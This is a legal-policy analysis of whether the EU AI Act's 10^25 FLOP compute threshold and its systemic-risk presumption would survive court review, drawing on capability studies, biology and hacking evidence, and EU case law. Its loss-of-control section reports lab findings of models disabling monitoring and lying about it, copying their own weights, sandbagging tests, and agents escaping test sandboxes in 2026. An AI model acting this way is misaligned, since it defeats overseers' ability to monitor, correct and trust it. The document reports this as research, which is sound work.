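After pre-training, the main training run, developers teach a language model to follow instructions and solve problems. This post-training increasingly relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely.

Post-training used to take very little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one post-training stage for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% of the compute used in pre-training. They put the share at about 20% for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reasons step by step before it answers, and admit that they would not have predicted this a year earlier.

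Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 show how much difference the later stages can make. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was responding to a proposal from OpenAI that developers use pre-training loss to set common limits on their progress. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, objected that pre-training loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces his figures for several OpenAI models, with their scores on a capability index:

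| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss, which normally indicates the largest pre-training effort, but o1 and o3 were more capable. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

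These figures show that any argument from pre-training scaling laws alone is out of date, but they do not refute the compute presumption. The legal count includes post-training, so the compute that turned a model like GPT-4o into one like o1 would count towards the 10^25 threshold. A court's expert would need the total compute for each model to test the presumption properly, and developers usually keep that secret.

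DeepSeek published enough detail to estimate R1's training compute roughly. R1 is built on V3, a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. For V3, the rule of thumb gives 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If post-training made up a fifth of the total, R1 took about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, well under half the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that R1's results were close to those of o1 on mathematics and programming tests. R1 was therefore probably outside the presumption even though it rivalled one of the most advanced models in the world, at least in those subjects.

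#### Reasoning at run time

Reasoning models such as o1 also use more compute each time they answer. They write out long intermediate steps first, and on hard problems more steps tend to produce better answers. This compute does not count towards the threshold, because the legal count covers only activities before release. A provider can therefore improve its customers' results by letting the model reason for longer, without increasing the model's training compute.

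Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

Run-time compute cannot fully replace training. Erben and colleagues regard enough pre-training as the foundation for everything that follows, and they cite research suggesting that broad reasoning ability improves markedly from about 1.6 billion parameters. But training a model of that size on ten trillion tokens would take only about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^25 threshold, so the need for some minimum of pre-training does little to justify setting the threshold there.

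#### Distillation

A developer can also use distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". The student acquires some of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute, so its own training compute does not include all the compute behind its performance. Carefully chosen synthetic data can have a similar effect. In one experiment the study describes, a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a school mathematics test with about 2% more compute.

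Whether a student model exceeds the threshold may depend on whether the Commission counts the teacher's compute. Suppose a student with 20 billion parameters is trained on 12 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A teacher with 400 billion parameters processes every token to produce the next-word probabilities used to train the student. Processing a token without training on it takes about two operations per parameter, so the teacher uses 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^13, or 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding this to the student's own compute brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which moves the student from far below the threshold to slightly above it.

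Erben and colleagues would count the compute the teacher uses in this example, because it is part of the student's training. They would exclude the compute used to produce a text dataset that a developer could reuse for other models, but they acknowledge that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. None of these approaches includes the compute used to train the teacher.

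### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that it grows about threefold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most of them work at Epoch AI and the others at Google DeepMind, which also funded the research.

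They first placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, using 1,324 test scores. On this scale, a model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test should score 50% on it. They then related each model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation share a training method and differ mainly in scale. The average estimate was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

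If that rate holds for three years, a capability that once needed 10^25 FLOP needs 10^25 / 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^22. Other estimates of the rate give very different results:

| Annual efficiency gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^22 |

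The ninefold figure also comes from Ho and colleagues, who looked only at the models with the most efficient algorithms. On the sixfold estimate, the model would fall below even the 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's working test for a general-purpose model after three years.

The calculation illustrates the direction of change better than its size. Ho and colleagues call their estimate highly uncertain, and the three Llama generations produce a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that efficiency improves equally at every scale, which it may not. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. If many real techniques behave like this, small training runs have benefited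 less than the table suggests.

Even so, the sixfold central estimate by Ho and colleagues suggests that efficiency was improving faster than training compute, which had grown four- to fivefold a year. Two months earlier, Erben and colleagues had reasoned that compute was still growing faster. The range around the sixfold estimate is too wide to show which view is right.

The legal effect depends on which models the threshold is meant to cover. If it is meant to cover only the leading models, a provider could argue that the presumption rightly leaves out a 2026 model that merely equals the best of 2023. But if the concern is a particular dangerous ability, that ability remains dangerous even after newer models surpass it, and the threshold gradually stops covering the models that have it.

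A model's capability depends almost as much on its age as on its training compute. On the sixfold estimate, developers need about 15 months of progress to do with 10^25 FLOP what previously took 10^26. A model just below the threshold may therefore be more capable than one that is well above it but two years older.

### The models on each side of the line

Epoch AI has published the most detailed list of models above the threshold, though it runs only to mid-2025. It contains 33 models that Epoch AI believes took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch AI thinks another 22 are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule them out. By then, the presumption already covered more models than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues consider useful.

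Some of the 33 models were trained with far less compute than the leaders. GPT-4, from March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Inflection-2, from later that year, took about 10^25. Grok-3, released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, about 22 times as much as GPT-4.

GPT-4 and o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, show the clearest mismatch between training compute and capability. Ho and colleagues gave GPT-4 a capability score of 1.60 and o4-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, 2.47. The top score in their table was 2.65, for GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks o4-mini was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP because it is so small. If that is right, the law presumes high-impact capabilities for GPT-4 but not for o4-mini, which was close to the best model available.

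Neither a company nor a court should rely too heavily on these estimates. Epoch AI describes only nine of the 33 as high-precision. It estimated the compute for several others from the models' test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. Using those estimates to show that compute predicts test scores would be circular.

A provider knows much more about its own model, but if the model is near the threshold, it can still be hard to tell which side it is on. Besides using the rule of thumb, engineers can multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed they actually achieved. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 sets of estimates, and the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend using the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures' product. If one method gives 8 × 10^24 and the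 other 1.12 × 10^25, the geometric mean is about 9.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, so the presumption doesn't apply.

The number of models above any fixed compute threshold will probably keep growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, its more cautious scenario gave about 10 models and its more aggressive one about 80. A threshold of 10^26 might soon cover more models than Erben and colleagues wanted, and would then need to be raised again.

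Recent information from Anthropic makes that increase look riskier than it did in 2025. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, quotes Anthropic co-founder McCandlish as saying that outsiders had overestimated the company's compute. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less, and that these included models that advanced the state of the art. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes post-training. A reply to the post notes that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

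If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26, as it was advised to, the presumption would not have covered most of that year's Claude models. McCandlish argued that regulators would miss capable models if they relied on such a threshold alone. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, and he expects this lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which gives the recommendation some weight. But he wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research, as well as training compute.

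The Commission can thus cite a leading developer to support the current threshold, while a provider of an older or weaker model can cite the Commission's own experts against it. Raising the threshold would exclude GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, but also some recent frontier models. Lowering it would include efficient new models and many more old ones. Erben and colleagues mention adding a condition about the date of development, which would allow a lower threshold without including older models, but warn that it would make the rules considerably more complicated.

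## The evidence that the most capable models pose large-scale risks

The presumption depends on inferring both that training compute tracks capability and that models this capable can cause large-scale harm. The evidence for the second inference is newer and more uneven. Most of it dates from 2025 and 2026, so it is more relevant to the Commission's current decisions than to what the legislature knew in 2024.

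No EU court has yet had to sort such material. *Pfizer* excludes measures founded on conjecture but does not demand proof, and a judge applying it might treat the main kinds of evidence as follows. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model.)

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Probable standing in an EU court |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiments | Whether access to a model changes what people can do | Scientific data, limited to the models and people in the experiment |
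| Independent evaluations | What a model can do in tests its developer did not run | Scientific data on capability, but only an indication of harm |
| Developers' system cards | Test results, and the company's own judgment of the danger | Scientific data where the company explains its method; otherwise an interested party's opinion |
| Recorded incidents | That a type of harm can occur outside a laboratory | Factual data, though a few cases reveal little about frequency |
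| Expert reviews | Where specialists agree and what they do not know | Close to the assessment *Pfizer* requires, if the reviewers are independent and cite their sources |
| Forecasts and theoretical arguments | What future models might do | Conjecture on their own, but useful for interpreting data |

The strength of the evidence depends on what a party uses it to prove. A high score on a hacking test is good evidence of a model's skill, but it is conjecture to present that score as the probability of an attack on a power grid.

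The broadest expert review is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a report that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. It surveys research published before December 2025 and was written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, nominated members of its advisory panel, but the writers had full control of the text. They found robust empirical evidence for some risks, such as those in cybersecurity, but had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for others.

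The Commission could cite the review to show that independent experts take the dangers seriously, as in *Alpharma*, where such reports took the place of a committee's opinion. But the review makes no policy recommendations, so the Commission could not use it to show that a particular threshold is right.

### Biological weapons

The fear is that a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen that they could not otherwise make. As with virginiamycin, the harm depends on a chain of events: the model must contain the necessary knowledge, a person must be able to turn it into laboratory work and must obtain materials and equipment, and the pathogen must then spread.

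The evidence for the model's knowledge is strong. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures.

#### The trial with 153 novices

The best experiment on whether people can use that knowledge, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found that models helped much less than the test scores might suggest. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour laboratory sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

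The researchers did not teach the participants any biology. They gave them a goal for each task, such as keeping human cells alive through three successive transfers, and participants had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. Together the tasks resembled reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus not known to cause disease. Their main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

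| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. The first row, which a provider would cite, rests on so few completions that the trial could have detected only a large effect. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for a significant result. The data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

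Hong and colleagues found weaker signs that the models helped. Participants with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers later pooled the results across tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

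The trial clearly counts as scientific data, and it suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help at most. It did not test 2026 models or people with prior training. Bengio and colleagues describe another study, in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless substitutes for steps towards a weapon, while earlier studies, some with small samples, had found little or no effect.

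Researchers use substitutes because a direct experiment could break the treaties on biological weapons. The Commission could therefore argue that the existing studies are as thorough as the circumstances allow, which is the standard in *Pfizer*. There is even less evidence about the steps outside the laboratory. Some experts think obtaining regulated materials and equipment remains a serious obstacle for novices, and nobody has measured how far AI reduces it.

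#### What developers say about their own models

In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model would help novices make a weapon. OpenAI did so for GPT-5 as a precaution, acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence". A developer's statement that it cannot rule out a danger is weaker in court than it sounds, because it is not evidence that the danger exists.

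By September 2026 Anthropic had gone further. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, it judged that the model could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". That meets the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model meets the higher threshold if it can do the work of the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of this.

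It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Anthropic's judgments give some support to the idea that danger rises with capability. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 above the lower threshold but considered the help from its less capable Sonnet 5 to be limited. These judgments are one company's view of a few products and can't replace a comparison across the industry.

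A judge would probably give more weight to the finding on the lower threshold than to the one on the higher. The first is an admission against the company's interests, because it comes with restrictions on its product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that only approved organisations can use the version with fewer restrictions, while the public version has filters for biology and hacking. The finding that a model stays below the higher threshold suits its developer.

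Outsiders can check that finding only in part. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and notes that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Anthropic also writes the thresholds itself. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the higher threshold used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. Since a 2026 revision, a model meets it only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet.

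### Hacking

A hacker must find a weakness in software, called a vulnerability, and then devise a way to use it, called an exploit. The evidence on AI is much clearer for devising exploits than for finding vulnerabilities.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before others had comparable tools. The company described a leap in the model's cyber capabilities, but sceptics suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares the public evidence by combining about fifteen tests, most of which measure the ability to build exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

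The researchers could not establish a similar leap in the model's ability to find weaknesses. Recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so the increase may reflect more searching as well as the model's ability. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked code library, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from the model. The start-up AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic publicised.

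This difference matters because Article 3(65) of the AI Act covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. If small models can find the same weaknesses, the risk is not specific to the most capable models. The results on exploits fit the definition much better.

The British government's AI Security Institute independently tested Claude Mythos Preview and reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. However, Quinn reports for the technology site Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model could do serious damage to well-defended systems.

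Criminals and government-linked groups already use AI in real cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues cite an intrusion, reported in November 2025, in which the attackers had a developer's models do 80 to 90% of the work. It is harder to tell whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, because better detection could also explain a rise in the figures. Defenders use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them.

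This evidence is new. According to Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2025 edition of the international report treated the danger as largely hypothetical, while the 2026 edition could cite actual attacks.

A court would have little reason today to treat the hacking risk as conjecture. The evidence is weaker on the scale of the harm. Tests show that a model can break into particular systems, but a claim of harm across the EU also requires assumptions about who gets the model, how quickly companies repair their software and how well they defend it. Epoch AI's researchers have data to support their forecast that wide access to such models would force companies to fix vulnerabilities much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

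### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments that were supposed to be secure (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Stan describes the first such incident to become public, in July, as the first documented case of an agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish.

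These incidents happened outside any simulation, so they are not hypothetical, and no person had told the agents to attack those companies. But they are few, and they affected individual organisations, not the EU market as a whole. They also began in the developers' own testing, so they are weaker evidence of what happens when customers use a released model.

In *Pfizer*, the Council used the case of the Dutch farmer as a sign that similar cases might follow and as one part of a larger body of evidence. The Commission could use the incidents in the same way.

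Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman who told providers in September to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. These remarks have no value as scientific evidence. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had by then obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing them, which may matter more for a court case. Its findings could give the Commission an assessment by public experts who do not work for a developer.

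### Loss of control

Some researchers fear a much worse outcome, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people either cannot regain control or can do so only through extreme sacrifices. An agent that breaks out of a test and is then stopped does not fit that description. According to Bengio and colleagues, the scenario requires AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and work in a setting that gives them the opportunity.

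Laboratory experiments provide evidence for parts of this. When researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about having done so. In another experiment, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and parameters, and the model copied them to a new server. Models have also deliberately scored lower on tests when they had information that a high score would restrict their use.

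Bengio and colleagues cautioned that the models showed this behaviour in particular laboratory settings and usually failed in basic ways or got caught. At the end of 2025, agents could not work reliably alone for long periods or complete all the steps needed to copy themselves across the internet. The researchers concluded that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. But the length of the tasks that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so this conclusion could soon be out of date.

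Some experts think AI could plausibly cause human extinction. Others think that AI will never acquire the abilities needed to do so, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Developers face the same uncertainty when they argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims to support the view that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, a tendency to act against people's intentions. Two of these are that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities and that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company lists as limitations that abilities may change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because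 the incidents had made it less certain.

In legal terms, the early links in this chain have scientific support, but the last one, irreversible loss of control over AI, does not. In *Pfizer*, the Council could show judges what the final harm would look like by pointing to patients whose infections no longer responded to other antibiotics. Nobody has observed an irreversible loss of control over AI, or anything close enough to serve as a model for it. Even the severity of the possible harm would not make up for that missing evidence. A court might accept loss of control as an additional reason for a measure that was also based on hacking and biological weapons, but a measure based on loss of control alone would be much easier to challenge.

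### Whether high capability means high risk

The AI Act classifies models mainly by capability, but a capable model may be fairly safe and a less capable one dangerous. Vanschoren (2025) made this point in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another of the six Joint Research Centre studies. He argues that a model with middling scores on general tests could still help with a cyberattack, and that those scores would not reveal this ability.

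He recommends adding safety benchmarks, which test directly whether a model produces harmful output or behaves dangerously. The Commission would then consider both a model's capability and its results on these tests. To save money, testers would run the most expensive evaluations only on models that exceed a capability threshold or that companies intend for high-risk fields.

The tests are not yet good enough to rely on that heavily. Vanschoren considers the tests for hacking quite mature, but those for harmful manipulation still at an early stage. He cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, in which many cover only a narrow problem and many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. He therefore wants human experts to keep trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, in addition to any fixed set of questions.

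Another problem with safety tests is that models increasingly distinguish them from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues. A good score may therefore show only that a model behaves well when it recognises a test, and better questions will not solve this.

Both a provider and the Commission could quote Vanschoren. A provider would point out that the Commission's own science service published his study, which rejects equating capability with risk. The editors of the collection add that "a clear scientific consensus has yet to be established" on these questions. The Commission would answer that precaution does not require consensus. It could also cite Vanschoren's view that high capabilities correlate strongly with the potential for harmful behaviour, and his proposal to keep capability as one of the two triggers. The study, which carries the same disclaimer as the one on compute, supports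 using capability to find models worth examining but gives much less support to the conclusion that such models are dangerous.

Specialised models weaken the link further. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of leading AI tools for biology, which found that 23% had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Many of these tools are not general-purpose models, or took relatively little compute to train, so a provider could argue that the Act regulates the wrong models to address biological risk. The Commission would answer that a large language model adds a different risk, because it can explain methods to a novice and operate the specialised tools for them.

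### Systemic risk as a name for uncertainty

Carey argues more generally that the Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do, instead of as a measurable category. He contrasts this with banking, where the term refers to the risk that one institution's collapse will spread to others, as happened in 2008. He writes that the risks from AI models are "speculative, diffuse" and bound up with the society in which people use them.

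Carey argues that, as a result, the law makes scientific uncertainty a permanent part of the rules and leaves providers to decide much of what counts as a systemic risk. He adds that the rules focus on models, although the harm would arise in the systems that companies build with them, many of which may escape close supervision. He objects to the concept of systemic risk but does not want general-purpose models to go unregulated.

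The precautionary principle exists for cases of uncertainty. In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio and colleagues describe the same dilemma but add that acting too early can lock in measures that do not work. A court should not treat these sources as wholly independent, since Yoshua Bengio chairs the international report and co-chairs the UN panel.

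The reply answers only part of Carey's criticism. An authority that is unsure how likely or serious a harm is must still name the harm and give scientific reasons to think it could happen. Bengio told the UN's audience that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause a catastrophe. That may justify research, but as a legal argument it comes close to the demand for zero risk that the court rejected in *Pfizer*.

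The criticism is therefore stronger for some harms than for others. For help with known biological weapons, and even more for hacking, the Commission can now describe how the harm would occur, cite tests and state what remains uncertain. Carey's August 2025 description of the risks as speculative no longer fits these two risks well, but it fits harm to democracy or to "society as a whole" much better. In experiments, AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written text, but Bengio and colleagues found that its use for manipulation in the real world was not yet widespread.

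Carey's point about leaving decisions to providers has become more important. Anthropic defines its own biology thresholds, decides how to test for them and announces whether its models have reached them. Carey is concerned with who holds that power, but leaving it with providers also creates a problem of evidence. If the Commission adopted a developer's conclusions without its own experts checking them, a company challenging the decision could argue that the independent assessment required by *Pfizer* had never taken place.

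## Challenging the 10^25 threshold itself

A provider that challenges the 10^25 threshold in Article 51(2) asks the EU courts to overrule the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which adopted the AI Act together. This is harder than overturning a Commission decision because the courts give the legislature more discretion and allow it to defend its choices with evidence that the Commission could not always use.

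### How judges review the legislature

In principle, the EU courts review a law on a complex technical subject much as they reviewed the ban in *Pfizer*. They look for a manifest error, and they find a measure disproportionate only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective, so showing that a better measure exists is not enough. In *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010), the Court of Justice said it could not replace the legislature's assessment of scientific facts with its own (paragraph 28).

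In practice, the legislature has more discretion, mainly for democratic reasons. In *Kingdom of Spain v Council of the European Union* (2006), the Court of Justice tied that discretion to the political responsibilities that the Treaties give the legislature. A law is usually a compromise between institutions with different aims, and no single official could give the reasons for every part of it.

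The duty to give reasons is therefore lighter for a general measure. The institutions need only describe the situation that led to the measure and its broad objectives, without justifying each technical choice. Recital 111 explains why lawmakers used training compute but not why they chose 10^25 over another figure, and a provider could not win on that omission alone. A Commission decision about one model needs fuller reasons, because the model's provider must be able to understand and contest them.

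When lawmakers cannot foresee a rule's effects exactly, judges hold their forecast unlawful only if it looks manifestly incorrect on the information the lawmakers had at the time.

Even with these allowances, the institutions must show that they actually exercised their discretion and considered all the relevant factors. At the very least, they must be able to set out "clearly and unequivocally" the basic facts on which their choice depended (*Spain*, paragraph 123). A provider's challenge is most likely to succeed if the institutions cannot set out those facts for the 10^25 threshold.

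### How 10^25 entered the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 predated the first generative AI tools, as Morrison Foerster notes in *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act*. The accompanying impact assessment dealt with uses of AI and estimated that 5 to 15% of applications would count as high-risk. The proposal did not regulate general-purpose models, so the assessment cannot have covered a compute threshold for them.

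*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written soon after the political deal, traces how the threshold emerged. The Council's negotiating position, agreed on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT launched, still concentrated on high-risk uses. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed duties for all "foundation models", then the usual term for large general-purpose models. The threshold appeared only in the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle a final text. Negotiators discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, a 100,000-fold range.

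The idea of a compute threshold came from research on AI governance. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested, as "one simple approach", treating any foundation model trained with more than about 10^26 FLOP as potentially dangerous. That October, a US executive order used the same figure in requiring developers to report on their largest models. Morrison Foerster points out that the EU's threshold was lower.

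Days before the final round of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy did not support the approach of Spain, which chaired the Council, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. France and Germany feared that rules on general-purpose models would put their companies at a disadvantage. The negotiators reached a provisional deal on the models in a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December 2023. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* describes the result as close to a compromise the Commission had proposed. A text from that session, reported in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), already contained automatic classification above 10^25 FLOP and an annex of criteria for other designations.

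The first criticism was that the threshold was too high. On 9 December the law professor Philipp Hacker wrote that, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. Hacker (2023) relied on a study by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which had compared models with the thresholds under discussion. The threshold therefore had a rationale, though the Act does not state it, because it lay just below the most advanced model of the day.

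The evidence on danger was thinner. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 listed risks such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* observes that OpenAI had found most of these risks in smaller models too, and that some of the others, such as self-replication, remained hypothetical. In November 2023 the EU also signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration is a political statement, but it shows which dangers lawmakers had in mind.

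The Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 and the Council in May. Some of the academic debate came too late to inform these decisions. Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds appeared in May 2024, and Hooker's critique in July, after the Act had been signed. None of the three institutions appears to have published an impact assessment of the threshold. The Commission papers that guided the deal were also not public when *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* was written, and they may contain analysis that would help defend the threshold.

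### The fuel additive case

*Afton* is the closest precedent. The case concerned MMT, a manganese compound that refiners add to petrol to raise its octane rating. In 2009 the Parliament and the Council limited it to 6 milligrams of manganese per litre from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. Afton, a manufacturer of MMT, challenged the limits in the High Court in London, which asked the Court of Justice whether they were valid.

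The Commission's impact assessment had proposed neither a ban on MMT nor a limit. A Parliament committee then called for a complete ban without stating its scientific basis, and Parliament and the Council adopted limits that nobody had assessed. According to Brick Court Chambers' summary, Afton argued that they had ignored the Commission's reasoned conclusion that no evidence justified a ban. Afton had also asked the institutions for the science behind the limits, and none of the documents it received contained any information on the risks of MMT.

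The Court of Justice upheld the limits. The impact assessment did not bind the Parliament or the Council, which were free to amend the proposal. The judges accepted that lawmakers had considered a Parliament workshop on MMT at which Afton had spoken, a Canadian study for car manufacturers, research from 2004, and a 2006 declaration by scientists on toxic metals. All of these were publicly available, so it did not matter that they were missing from the documents Afton received.

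The judges also accepted that no public or independent body had assessed the effects of MMT on health. The industry studies reached different conclusions depending on whether carmakers or MMT producers had carried them out. The court considered that this uncertainty justified precaution. It repeated that precaution requires a comprehensive risk assessment based on the most reliable data, but did not find the law invalid for lack of one.

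Afton also argued that the specific figures had no scientific basis. The court replied that more precise information for setting the right limit could not exist, because the nature of the harm was uncertain (paragraph 66). A provider that asked why the threshold is 10^25 rather than 3 × 10^25 would get much the same answer.

A provider could still distinguish *Afton* on two grounds. The studies in that case concerned MMT itself, whereas most of the evidence in 2023 concerned advanced models in general, and none of it measured how danger changes around 10^25 FLOP. The fuel directive also required the Commission to assess the risks of metallic additives, develop a test method and report by the end of 2012, after which the limit had to be revised in light of the results. The court relied on these requirements when it described the limit as temporary. Recital 111, in the European Commission's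 online edition, likewise refers to an "initial threshold", but Article 51 sets no deadline for studying or reconsidering it.

The comparison of burdens favours the Commission. The court upheld the limits on MMT even though Afton said they amounted to a ban, whereas a designated AI provider can keep selling its model. But the judges noted how little MMT Afton sold in Europe, and leading AI developers have much more at stake there.

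### When missing facts are fatal

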